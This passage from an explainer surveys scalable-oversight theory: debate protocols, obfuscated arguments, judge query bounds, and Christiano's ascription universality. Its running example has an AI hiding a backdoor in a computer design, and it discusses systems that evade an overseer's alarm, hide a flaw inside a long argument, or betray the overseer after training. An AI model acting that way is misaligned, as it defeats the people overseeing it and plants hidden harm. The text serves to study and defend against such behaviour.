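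Alice could try to cheat by changing every probability by too little for a sample of answers to show. Over thousands of steps, these changes might reverse the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring M to satisfy a Lipschitz condition with constant K, which means that replacing the oracle with a similar one changes the probability of a final yes by less than K times the largest change in any single judgement. If K is 2 and no judgement shifts by more than one percentage point, the final probability shifts by less than two points. The judge tolerates an error of up to about 1/(600K) in each probability Alice states, so errors of that size at every step would change the final probability by less than 1/600.

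The number of human answers grows with K², not with the length of the computation. For a plan that pools many studies, K may be small, because no single judgement matters much. For a plan in which any judgement could decide the result, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol may need more judgements than the plan itself. Even with K equal to 1, the judge would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question under the constants in the published protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose those constants to make a proof work, and their computer-checked version uses different ones. The theorem shows how the number of answers grows, but it doesn't estimate how many a real project would need.

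The model also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, which may overstate their ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions, a problem that later protocols for faulty oracles address.

### A thousand steps and one hidden flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the complete argument. If she had written a large piece of software, she would have to explain why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. In recursive debate, she states a few subclaims and expands only the one that Bob disputes, as in the counting game. Recursive debate therefore seemed able to handle arguments too long for anyone to write down, but in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way it could fail.

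Suppose Alice argues in a thousand steps that the computer is safe. One step is false, and she has arranged the argument so that neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the conclusion is false but can only guess where to attack. He picks a sound step 999 times out of 1,000, in which case the judge finds nothing wrong with it and Alice wins. He would need about 700 independent attempts to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

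The judge can't guard against dishonest debaters by distrusting long arguments. A judge who is 99.9% sure of each step in a thousand-step argument should be only about 37% sure that every step is right, if the mistakes are independent. But an honest argument of that length looks exactly the same to the judge as a dishonest one, so the judge must either reject both and lose many true conclusions, or accept both and give dishonest debaters an easy way to win.

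Bob can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. The standard Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't find the factors, and no known method finds them efficiently. Alice can claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and see that she must be wrong. But to show which range contains a factor, Bob would have to factor the number, and much of internet security depends on that being infeasible. Obfuscated arguments also arose without prompting in early debate experiments.

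An obfuscated argument doesn't make the human standard wrong. The person would still reject the false step if somebody showed it to them, and M^𝒪(x) is the same as before. But the debate no longer leads to that answer, because even a perfect oracle at the bottom of the tree can't help if nobody knows which question to ask it.

### Making Alice find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and at the end a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

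In the thousand-step argument, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives every step a 99.9% chance of being true, but the conclusion no chance. Alice has to show that one of his estimates is badly wrong, and her reward is proportional to the error. If she picks a true step, the error is only 0.001. She could expose a large error only by identifying the false step, which she can't do if she has hidden it from herself as well. At the start of the debate, she is rewarded only to the extent that Bob's estimate agrees with her answer, so she also gains little there from a false claim that he thinks unlikely.

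Bob might also lie by giving absurd probabilities to Alice's true claims. The rewards therefore grow in each round, and the largest reward depends on the human's judgement at the end, so an honest Alice can lose every earlier round and still win overall.

To find good estimates, Bob repeatedly simulates Alice and adjusts his probabilities until she can no longer find errors in them. The computation this takes includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 64 when Alice splits a claim in two and more than a billion when she splits it into ten, so in practice she would have to divide a thousand-step argument over several rounds.

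An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of changing from its true value. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the changes are arranged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or one-sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of changing and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a thousand-step argument where every step must hold, if one step is chosen at random and made false, each step has a 1/1,000 chance of changing and the conclusion is again certain to change, so ρ is 1,000.

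The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol can't distinguish a true one from a false one, and it rejects both. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious anyway of arguments that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgements. This is reasonable for a review of drug trials but less reassuring for the engineer, because a computer is free of backdoors only if every part of it is, and such a claim is as unstable as the thousand-step argument. Alice needs only one stable argument, and she might build it from overlapping tests so that no single test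 is decisive, but it is unclear whether such tests exist for a well-hidden backdoor.

The guarantee also applies only on average. For any fixed strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that does well against it over the whole range of questions, but Alice may still win on a small fraction of false claims. A company that asks about one computer therefore has no assurance that she won't win with a false claim about it.

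### How many judgements a debate needs

Two papers from 2026 calculate how much checking the judge has to do, and their results seem to conflict at first. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly. In its method, Alice writes down the value of every logic gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob then points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob means and three give its output and two inputs.

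Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They conclude that a million-bit question requires around 20 reads, however complex the problem is. Strictly, 20 is the minimum for any problem in which every bit can matter. If the judge's checking procedure needed a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates (the cube of the question's length), their formula would give about 63. That is still very few, and a judge who chooses at random which bits to read can't manage with many fewer.

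However, deciding whether a study has a clear flaw is different from reading a bit. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which gate to point to and obfuscated arguments can't arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with ordinary computing limits and questions put to a human oracle among the problems they have not solved.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a successor to the work on prover-estimator debate, instead count how many times the human oracle is consulted. In their protocol, Alice divides her claim into parts and gives an answer for each. Bob can win at once by showing that the result is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, so he never has to know which part is false. The debate then continues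 on the part he picked.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support some statistical assumption, when at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single mistake reverses the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him reject that argument solely because it is so sensitive to error.

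The bound again depends on ρ, because Li and colleagues show that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory. In a debate with d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, this is one chance in 64, and about 300 repetitions would raise it to 99%. If each level had 99 papers or subclaims, a full search would cover 970,299 items. Unlike the earlier protocol, this one covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does.

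Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the person purely as an oracle. Suppose Bob and the judge want to be right at least 90% of the time about an argument with a thousand steps, all of which must hold. Together they must consult human judgement at least 800 times. Most of those consultations can be Bob's predictions of what people would say, and doubly-efficient debate can reduce the questions that reach a real person to one.

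Dividing the argument differently doesn't avoid the problem. If Alice repeatedly splits it in half, each split has a ρ of only 2, but ten levels of splits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To do better, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgements relate to one another, instead of treating each as an isolated answer. Debate theory has so far avoided any such assumption about people.

### Whether the judge will answer the question

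All of these results assume that a person answers the question they are asked. In ordinary debates the judge's task is less definite, because many statements go unchallenged. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) asked other researchers what the judge should do. Christiano proposed a rule based on the length of the debate. With no time for debate, the judge makes their best guess. If the debate can last N + 1 steps and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of N steps. Like HCH with a budget, the rule defines each case in terms of a smaller one. An obfuscated argument would mislead a judge who followed this rule, because the false step goes unchallenged even though Alice couldn't have defended it.

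Joe Collman doubts that human judges will follow such instructions. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, he imagines a debate on the question "What is 2 + 2?". Alice says 4. Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues convincingly that rewarding his answer would be best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences may choose Bob. The judge could use Bob's information even if Alice won, but the verdict also trains the debaters, and a win for Bob encourages them to offer more information of this kind. With the best possible play, a debater can nearly always say something more valuable than the answer, and it usually has nothing to do with the question.

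Collman is more than 99% confident that this would happen if the debaters played optimally before human judges who decide by consequences. He is less sure that it matters in practice, and gives a 70% probability that he hasn't missed a simple fix and that the problem is too serious to ignore. He doesn't claim that the resulting system would be harmful. A debater that always gave the most useful information might be very valuable, but developers could no longer steer it by choosing the questions, and it would have more room to find answers that exploit the judge's biases.

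One commenter thought the argument depended on the judge being irrational. The commenter reasoned that if rewarding answers like Bob's is bad for training, a sensible judge will realise this and refuse. If the judge rewards them anyway, Bob has manipulated the judge, which is an older and more familiar worry. Collman replied that a judge could think the practice bad in general and still believe, perhaps correctly, that this case was an exception. For example, if someone asks when to have lunch while the building is on fire, "There's a fire!" is the better reply. He worries that if a system sometimes ignores the question for good reasons, it will be harder to notice when it does so for bad ones.

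Another commenter expected extremely capable debaters to damage the judge's mind long before they offered useful plans. Collman accepted that debate can fail in many ways, but he was describing the case where it works and the judge comes to believe only true things. Even then, the judge may know that 4 is the better answer to the question and still decide that Bob should win.

Collman considers several remedies. Developers could discard the winning answer whenever a human judges the debate, but the judge would still be sending a training signal. They could look for a judge who always follows rules, but a debater might talk the judge out of it, and few people would want such an inflexible person's values to guide the system. They could add a third AI system to argue for following the rules, but if its arguments were persuasive, the debaters would already be using them. He thinks limiting the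 debaters to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers would remove the problem in practice but make the system much less useful. He also expects less trouble when judges see only a small part of a debate, perhaps 1,000 characters from each side.

The formal protocols already have both of these features. In the caffeine example, the people who settle the dispute see one study and say whether it has a clear flaw. They never compare Alice's answer with a plan to save the world, so Collman's argument has much less force there than in a free-form debate. It could still apply if the material shown to them gave them a reason to care about the consequences of their answer. Answers influenced by those consequences would not count as errors in the mathematics, because the oracle's answers are whatever people actually say, and the theorems guarantee agreement with a computation built from those answers.

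## What it means for an overseer to know as much as the machine

In debate's theorems, an answer is correct if it matches a specified computation. This doesn't help an engineer who worries that an AI system has put a backdoor into a computer design without mentioning it, because nobody has written down what the system knows, and the system may not hold that knowledge in words. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano tries to define what it would take for an overseer to know everything such a system knows, a property he calls ascription universality. He hoped better definitions would follow, and chose an awkward name partly to keep simpler ones free for them.

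### Asking the overseer

Let A be the overseer, which can be any system that answers questions, such as a person with assistants, a judged debate or HCH. A's beliefs are the answers it gives to questions in a fixed language, such as English with compound terms of any length. For example, if A is asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and replies "probably, though it's hard to be sure", that reply is its belief.

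This would be a poor general account of belief, because it would miss the beliefs of someone who speaks only Spanish and get a liar's beliefs wrong. Christiano accepts it for the overseer because amplification and debate can use only what the overseer can report. An overseer that had noticed the backdoor but couldn't say so when asked would be no use to the company. He allows that A may have beliefs the language can't express, though their consequences may show up in answers to other questions.

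### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

The same method won't work for the machine, because it may answer that there is no backdoor. Christiano therefore considers other kinds of belief ascription, which are rules for inferring a computation C's beliefs from its answers, choices or inner workings.

The simplest rule is to take C's answers at face value, or to look for hidden facts that would explain them. Another is to assume that C is trying to achieve something and work out what it must believe for its choices to make sense. If a chess program is trying to win, its move may show that it expects Black to win a certain line, or that it values a pawn at three tempi (three moves' worth of time). A further rule is to look at how C's output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for 113,327 but would have returned 0 had the number been composite, then by this rule it knows that 113,327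 is prime. The rule is hard to state exactly because 113,327 could not have been composite, and Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make it precise.

These rules may disagree about the system that designed the computer. When asked directly, it says the design is sound. But the odd position of one block of circuitry may make sense only if the system is trying to let an attacker in and believes the block will do so. If the system would have put the block somewhere else had the block not opened a way in, the last rule also implies that the system knows about the backdoor.

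Christiano doubts that there is a single right answer even about what a person "really" believes, so he asks the overseer to compete with every reasonable ascription instead of choosing one rule. One could also ascribe beliefs to just one part of a computation, or ascribe two sets of beliefs to a system that answers differently in Spanish and English. Nobody could apply some of these rules to a large neural network, but that doesn't matter because the rules only define the standard.

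An ascription of beliefs to a machine is reasonable, roughly, if it doesn't do the "hard work" itself. Rohin Shah, in a later summary of the idea, gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to every question. The program says "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but crediting it with believing the theorem would be unreasonable. Christiano offers no exact test for reasonableness and calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

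### Why nobody can be more accurate about everything

Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's beliefs and 𝔼² the machine's beliefs under some ascription. Each is a table that gives an expected value for every quantity. For a yes-or-no question, with yes written as 1 and no as 0, the expected value is the probability of yes. 𝔼¹ can be better informed than 𝔼² without being closer to the truth on every question, since even someone who knows strictly more can't achieve that.

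Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins, and the first lands heads and the second tails. One person has seen the first coin and another has seen neither. The person who saw the first coin gives a probability of 1/2 that both are heads, and the person who saw neither gives 1/4. The coins are not both heads, so the less informed person is closer to the truth. More information helps on average, but almost any true fact will move some beliefs in the wrong direction. A machine may also get lucky by making a correct assumption that a sensible overseer would have called silly.

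Comparing knowledge might avoid this, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge, but Christiano had no definition of knowledge or justified belief. He instead introduced an observer with beliefs 𝔼 and considered whether this observer would always defer to the overseer's beliefs.

### The formula

The overseer's beliefs 𝔼¹ dominate the machine's beliefs 𝔼² from the vantage point 𝔼 if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

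for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols mean the following:

- X is the quantity in question, and "bounded" means that it stays within fixed limits.
- 𝔼¹[X] is the overseer's estimate of X.
- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the machine is almost certain that there is a backdoor".
- The vertical bar means "given that".
- 𝔼 is what the observer expects.

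The left side is therefore the observer's own estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate to be. The two must agree whatever the observer learns. If the observer learns that the overseer's estimate is about 0.3 and the machine's is about 0.8, their own estimate should also be about 0.3.

A property is "nice", roughly, if it is simple to define and someone could confirm it by looking up a finite number of entries in the two tables to limited precision. The restriction is there because questions that refer to the overseer's own answer can be paradoxical. For example, let X be 1 if the overseer gives a probability below one half that X is 1, and 0 otherwise. Whatever probability the overseer gives, it will be off by at least one half. Christiano thinks a restriction of this kind is the least that could avoid such paradoxes, but he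 isn't sure the formula is exactly right.

Shah points out that the formula requires the observer to adopt the overseer's answer once they hear it, even if they believed something else before. If Φ is the information that the overseer's estimate is y, then the right side is y, so the left side must be y too. However, Φ covers only the overseer and this one machine, so the observer might still trust a different machine over the overseer.

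Dominance also depends on how the overseer reaches its answers. One overseer might calculate an estimate carefully while another is programmed with the same number as a guess. An observer who doesn't already know the answer has reason to trust only the first.

### The backdoor calculation

Let X be 1 if the computer design has a working backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The observer starts with a 10% probability that there is a backdoor and is certain that the machine knows whether there is one, so 𝔼²[X] equals X. Out of 1,000 such designs, 100 would have backdoors.

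An overseer that gives every design a 10% chance of having a backdoor is right about the proportion. If the observer learns nothing more, both sides of the formula are 0.1. But if the observer learns that the machine gives a design a 100% chance of having a backdoor, the left side becomes 1 while the right side stays at 0.1, so this overseer doesn't dominate the machine.

Another overseer inspects each design and raises an alarm for 95% of those with backdoors and 5% of those without. It raises 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so the probability of a backdoor after an alarm is

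(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 68%.

Five of the 860 designs that raise no alarm have backdoors, or about 0.6%. If the overseer reports 68% after an alarm and 0.6% otherwise, it is calibrated, because its stated probabilities match how often backdoors occur. Someone who knew only those probabilities could not improve on them. But if the alarm sounds and the observer learns that the machine puts the probability of a backdoor at 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.68. If there is no alarm and the machine puts the probability at 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 0.006.

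That last case covers only five designs in 1,000 if backdoors turn up at random. But if the system can predict when the alarm will fail to go off, training that rewards designs for not setting it off will favour backdoors of this kind.

A third overseer can read what the machine knows, so 𝔼¹[X] = 𝔼²[X] = X. Both sides of the formula are then equal for any Φ, and the overseer dominates the machine on this question. Full dominance requires the overseer to dominate the machine on every other question too.

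An overseer only has to match the information in the machine's beliefs, so it doesn't always have to agree with them. Suppose a different machine believes that every design has a backdoor. The observer learns nothing about any particular design from this belief, so they still put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, and the overseer that always says 10% now passes.

### Letting the overseer's resources grow

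No fixed overseer A can dominate every computation, because there are always larger computations with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore replaces A with a family of overseers, A[C], whose resources depend on the computation C. In the idealised case, they depend only on the complexity of C. For example, he hopes that a debate with n rounds would dominate any fast computation with n − 1 alternations (switches between "there is" and "for all"). In the practical case, A[C] can also use C itself as a hint, as when debaters are trained together with the network they are arguing about.

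He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. One aim is for max-HCH with a budget of kn to dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 2, the overseer would need about twice the resources of the system it oversees, however large that system became. If k had to grow with n, the most powerful systems would be the hardest to oversee.

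A family A[·] is ascription universal if, for every computation C, the beliefs that A[C] states when asked dominate the beliefs that any reasonable rule ascribes to C. Whether a family is ascription universal depends on the chosen language and vantage point 𝔼.

Shah explains how such an overseer would help in training. Let U(a) be how good an action a is, and suppose the overseer rewards each action with its own estimate, 𝔼¹[U(a)]. If the trained system prefers the action with the higher reward and chooses a₁ over a₂, the overseer must expect U(a₁) − U(a₂) to be positive. With this difference as X, the formula implies that the observer must expect it to be positive too, and so believes that the system chose the better action, even without knowing the system's reasons.

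This argument assumes that the system keeps choosing what the overseer would reward after training ends. Shah notes that a system might behave well until some rare event occurs, and may not "know" beforehand what it will do then. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described how training might search for the best moment to betray the overseer and store the result in the network's weights, as in a lookup table. Nobody would ascribe beliefs to a lookup table, so an overseer could know as much as the finished network and still miss the plan. The overseer therefore has to know as much as the whole training process, as well as the network it produces.

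### Why the observer's opinion counts

Ascription universality requires the observer to *believe* that A[C] is better informed than C. Christiano thinks that requiring A[C] to actually be better informed is clearly too much, but that the observer's belief is probably enough. He reasons that people worry about AI safety because they have an argument that something will go wrong. If C plans to trick A[C], and the observer doesn't expect the plan to work, that argument no longer gives the observer a reason to worry. Something bad might still happen, and Christiano would keep looking for other reasons to expect it.

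Wei Dai asked whether "expect" here meant a probability above one half. Christiano replied that he meant something much stronger. The observer must think C has no expected advantage over A[C] in finding an attack. If C is doing something that A[C] can't detect, that should not be evidence that anything bad is about to happen. The overseer with the alarm fails this test even though it misses a backdoor in only one design out of 200.

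Christiano also considered a design that exploits a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as being too optimistic about certain activities. He says that if C knows about the flaw, A[C] does too, and that if A[C] keeps reasoning the same way, it in some sense endorses doing so. This is less reassuring than his answer about undetected attacks, because people can know that flattery sways them and still be swayed by it.

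Someone who searched through enough computations might also find one that tricks the overseer by luck. Christiano addresses this by treating the entire process, including the search, as the computation the overseer must dominate.

Christiano argues that an observer can trust reasoning because of its good record, without an explanation of it. If observers trusted only reasoning they could follow, the overseer could ignore everything else, and the standard would be too easy to meet. Suppose C tries many simple programs until it finds one that labels a collection of photographs correctly, and then uses it on new ones. The observer may expect the new labels to be right without knowing how the program works. To dominate C, the overseer has to understand whatever pattern the program uses, such as a curve that often appears in pictures of dogs.

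### Whose vantage point

A subjective standard gives different results for different observers. Suppose Paul has read that the supplier of the computer's memory chips has sold compromised parts before, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a backdoor. Alice, who judges the debate, hasn't read this and says 10%. Even if Paul learns nothing about the machine, the left side of the formula is 0.3 and the right side is 0.1. A debate judged by Alice can be universal for Paul only if he believes she knows everything he knows.

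Christiano doesn't think this is necessarily a serious problem. Google engineers might conclude that their AI system serves its users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees, as can happen with any product. The engineers could have the system defer to the user's beliefs in such cases, but somebody eventually has to judge whether the system serves the user.

One commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* pointed out that the observer might have just thought of a random number. No overseer could know it, so the formula could never hold. The commenter suggested a weaker condition:

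𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

This condition allows the observer to know more than the overseer, but requires that once the observer hears the overseer's answer, nothing else about the overseer or the machine changes the observer's estimate. Christiano agreed that relaxing the requirement would be good, but gave an abstract counterexample to this version. In terms of the computer, suppose exactly one of its two network ports has a backdoor, and both the machine and the overseer know which. Only Paul knows that the customer will use port 1. The overseer puts the chance that an attacker will be able to reach this customer at 50%, and Paul agrees after hearing this answer. If he then learns that the machine believes the backdoor is in port 1, his estimate rises to 100%. The overseer therefore fails the weaker condition even though it knows everything the machine knows.

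Choosing a vantage point is harder with a low-bandwidth overseer, such as the engineer who sees only ten words at a time. Christiano thinks debate and HCH need some such restriction to be universal. But the restriction removes knowledge that an ordinary observer has, so the restricted overseer can't be universal from that observer's vantage point. Christiano suggests judging it from an "impoverished" vantage point that lacks the same knowledge, then asking whether that vantage point is good enough for people to feel safe. He admits that this risks begging the question, but thinks it is probably all right.

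The backdoor calculation shows the risk. Suppose the impoverished observer doesn't realise that the machine's beliefs about backdoors are better than chance. When this observer learns that the machine is sure of a backdoor, they still put the chance of one at 10%, so the overseer that always says 10% passes the test, and only a better-informed observer could tell that it should have failed.

Wei Dai objected that people should by default trust an impoverished perspective less than their own, and that Christiano hadn't explained why they should do otherwise. Dai thought a large part of the theory was missing. In reply, Christiano gave the example of someone who learns that they would expect good results from an AI system if they knew little chemistry. He thought this person should be pleased, even though the system might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He also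 expected that any proof that an AI system is safe would have to start from an impoverished perspective, because nobody could write everything they know into a proof.

The chemistry example is convincing only if the danger probably lies outside chemistry, because the restricted engineer lacks the kind of knowledge that might reveal a backdoor. Christiano thought such statements were needed because the definition was deficient, and he expected to change it before anyone relied on it.

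### Whether the interpreter supplies the beliefs

Another commenter, who had earlier argued that nobody can in general deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, thought beliefs raise the same problem. A bad chess move may come from a false belief about the position or from a poor choice based on a true one. Unless the player is perfectly rational, the interpreter has to decide which kinds of mistake the player makes. The commenter concluded that the interpreter is then "prescribing beliefs" instead of ascribing them.

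Christiano answered part of this objection when someone asked him whether a program that adds numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, or whether an image converter believes one format is better than another. He said he wasn't assuming there is a fact of the matter about what a program believes. An interpreter could even say the adding program has a belief about what pleases God. Fixed beliefs like this don't make the program harder to dominate, for the same reason a machine that believes every design has a backdoor is easy to dominate. A computation is hard to dominate only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

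A rule that misreads the machine's beliefs doesn't make the overseer's task easier either. Suppose the rule gets everything backwards, so that whenever the machine has hidden a backdoor, the rule ascribes to it the belief that the design is clean. An observer who knows how the rule works can reverse these beliefs and learn as much as from correct ones, so the overseer with the alarm would fail whether the rule was correct or backwards.

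The more serious problem comes from rules that do the hard work themselves. For example, an interpreter could search exhaustively for backdoors and ascribe the results to the program that drew the circuit diagram. That program would then count as knowing about every backdoor, and an overseer only slightly more powerful than it could not know as much. Christiano excludes such rules, but any rule for reading beliefs off a neural network has to do some work, and he doesn't specify how much is too much. A very strict limit would leave out beliefs that the system uses but that are difficult to decode. Google DeepMind's safety strategy in effect sets the limit at what a small probe could detect in the system's activations.

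Later research has tried to make ascription more exact. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a more formal version for systems that take inputs and produce outputs that may be partly random. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how well an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. They consider these beliefs useful for predicting what the agent will do in new situations. This suggests a test of whether an ascription is reasonable, but more than one ascription may pass it. For example, a chess program trying to win and one trying to look like a strong human player may make the same moves.

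### Justified belief and later work

Christiano hoped that a better definition would not depend on a vantage point. It would probably use justified belief, so that the overseer had to match whatever C had good reason to believe but could ignore its lucky guesses. Paul's private knowledge about the chip supplier would then no longer count against a debate judged by Alice. Christiano called this a hard problem and saw no immediate way to approach it. Philosophers had worked extensively on similar problems, but he thought they had not made enough progress for his purposes.

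Adam Shimi, who wrote an explanation of universality for other alignment researchers, thought the problem mattered more than the definition. On his reading, Christiano was asking what it means to understand a computation completely, and the definition was a first attempt at an answer. The subjective standard bothered Shimi at first because it seemed to mean that a risk doesn't matter if people can't see it. Hubinger reminded him that the observer must still trust the overseer after receiving any finite information about the two sets of beliefs. Shimi found this much more convincing, though he still wasn't sure it was enough. He also noticed that Shah and Hubinger both considered universality one of the most exciting ideas of recent years, yet almost nobody had debated or criticised it.

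Shah came to think that the best reason to care about the idea was the problem of an overseer who doesn't know everything the trained system knows. He was unsure whether an overseer could put into plain English the information that a computation represents in some other form. He also pointed out that an argument chosen because it is convincing may be convincing for the wrong reasons, and that Christiano's definition doesn't rule this out. If an invalid argument persuades both the overseer and the observer, the two sides of the formula can be equal even though both people are wrong.

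*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats the closely related problem of getting a machine to report what it knows. It represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world and calls the agent honest if it reports those beliefs accurately. Honesty is easier to define this way than under Christiano's standard, because the definition starts from one set of beliefs instead of every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the machine. In the paper's example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine either, so they can't reward the system directly for a correct answer.

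Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The agent may instead learn to predict what the evaluator would accept as true. As long as the evaluator is right, this agent gives the same answers as an honest one and receives the same reward. If the evaluator later overlooks a backdoor in a computer design, the honest agent reports it and the other calls the design safe. Even an overseer who knew everything during training would therefore not be enough to guarantee honesty if it judged only the system's answers. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internals, as Christiano's practical version of the overseer would.

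## Kinds of machine reasoning a human-based overseer may fail to follow

An overseer who has to know everything a computation knows will find some computations much harder than others. In an appendix to *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considers how HCH might keep up with the machine in four cases, though he calls the discussion extremely informal.

In three of the cases, as in the earlier example of labelling photographs, a computation searches for a program that correctly answers questions whose answers people already know, then runs it on new ones. In the fourth, a machine designs another reasoner.

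### Deduction from axioms

Suppose a program answers questions about a poker game. It takes the facts of a hand, adds axioms such as the rules of poker and a rule that Bob's eyes twitch more often when he lies, and deduces a few statements. On a natural reading, the program knows every statement it deduces, including those it never outputs.

People in HCH can check each deduction because each is a small step. They also need a reason to believe the axioms, and the program's answers to old questions can provide one. Suppose they start by giving the axiom about Bob a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. The program then gets 20 old questions right, and each right answer had a 90% chance if the axiom is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Getting all 20 right is (0.9/0.5)²⁰, or about 127,000, times more likely if the axiom is true, which raises the axiom's probability to about 99%.

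The low starting probability matters because the search may have tried millions of programs, and about one in a million programs that guessed would get all 20 answers right. If the axiom's starting probability had been one in a million, the same record would raise it only to about 11%.

This method requires HCH to see the old questions and answers, and it requires axioms that people can understand. Christiano notes that a deductive program might use concepts that nobody has a word for.

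### Simulation and bridging hypotheses

Another program answers questions by simulating a physical situation and reading the answer off the result. HCH can learn to trust the simulation's laws of motion the way it learns to trust the axioms, by checking how well they account for past observations. But suppose the program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. The simulation contains the position of every atom in Bob's face but nothing labelled "Bob" or "smiling". Christiano assumes that some reasonable rule would still credit the computation with beliefs about the two people, though he admits that the meaning of "reasonable" becomes unclear here.

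To match those beliefs, HCH needs a bridging hypothesis, a guess that links the machine's internal quantities to things people have words for. It might guess that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice and certain vibrations in the air are her speech. HCH can test the guess by how much it explains. If it is right, the cluster should turn round when someone says Alice's name, and it should never be in two places at once. A guess that identified a coat stand as Alice would explain much less.

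Someone has to find the right guess among a vast number of wrong ones. Christiano hopes this search is not much harder than the original search for the simulation, because a simulation that accounts for many everyday facts must already contain part of the link to them. If he is wrong, the overseer could need far more resources than the machine, but the standard requires an overseer that is only slightly more powerful.

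### A method no person would recognise

Christiano's third case is a hypothetical program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. The program builds a square table with one row and one column for each of many uncertain statements, such as "the central bank will cut interest rates" and "oil will get cheaper". The number where two statements meet represents the probability that both are true. Where a statement meets itself, the number represents the probability of that statement alone, so one corner of the table contains the forecast.

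The program chooses all these numbers together, using rules that any sensible set of probabilities must obey. For example, if the news has established that the bank will cut rates, the probability of a rate cut and cheaper oil must equal the probability of cheaper oil. If those two events together guarantee higher airline profits, then a rate cut with higher profits must be at least as likely as a rate cut with cheaper oil. Many tables obey all the rules, so the program chooses the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table. Roughly, this table assumes no connections between statements beyond those the rules require.

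The table has no labels, so an overseer sees only numbers. The machine's knowledge includes all of them, but the overseer can check only the forecast in the corner, by comparing it with what happened in the market.

A mathematician could give a partial argument for why such tables should be accurate, but Christiano doesn't want the overseer to depend on that argument. It might be harder to find than the program, and a version that people could follow might be far longer than the program. Other successful methods may have no such argument. The overseer therefore has to infer from the program's success that the rest of the table is worth believing. This again requires a bridging hypothesis that identifies which row represents the rate cut and which represents the oil price.

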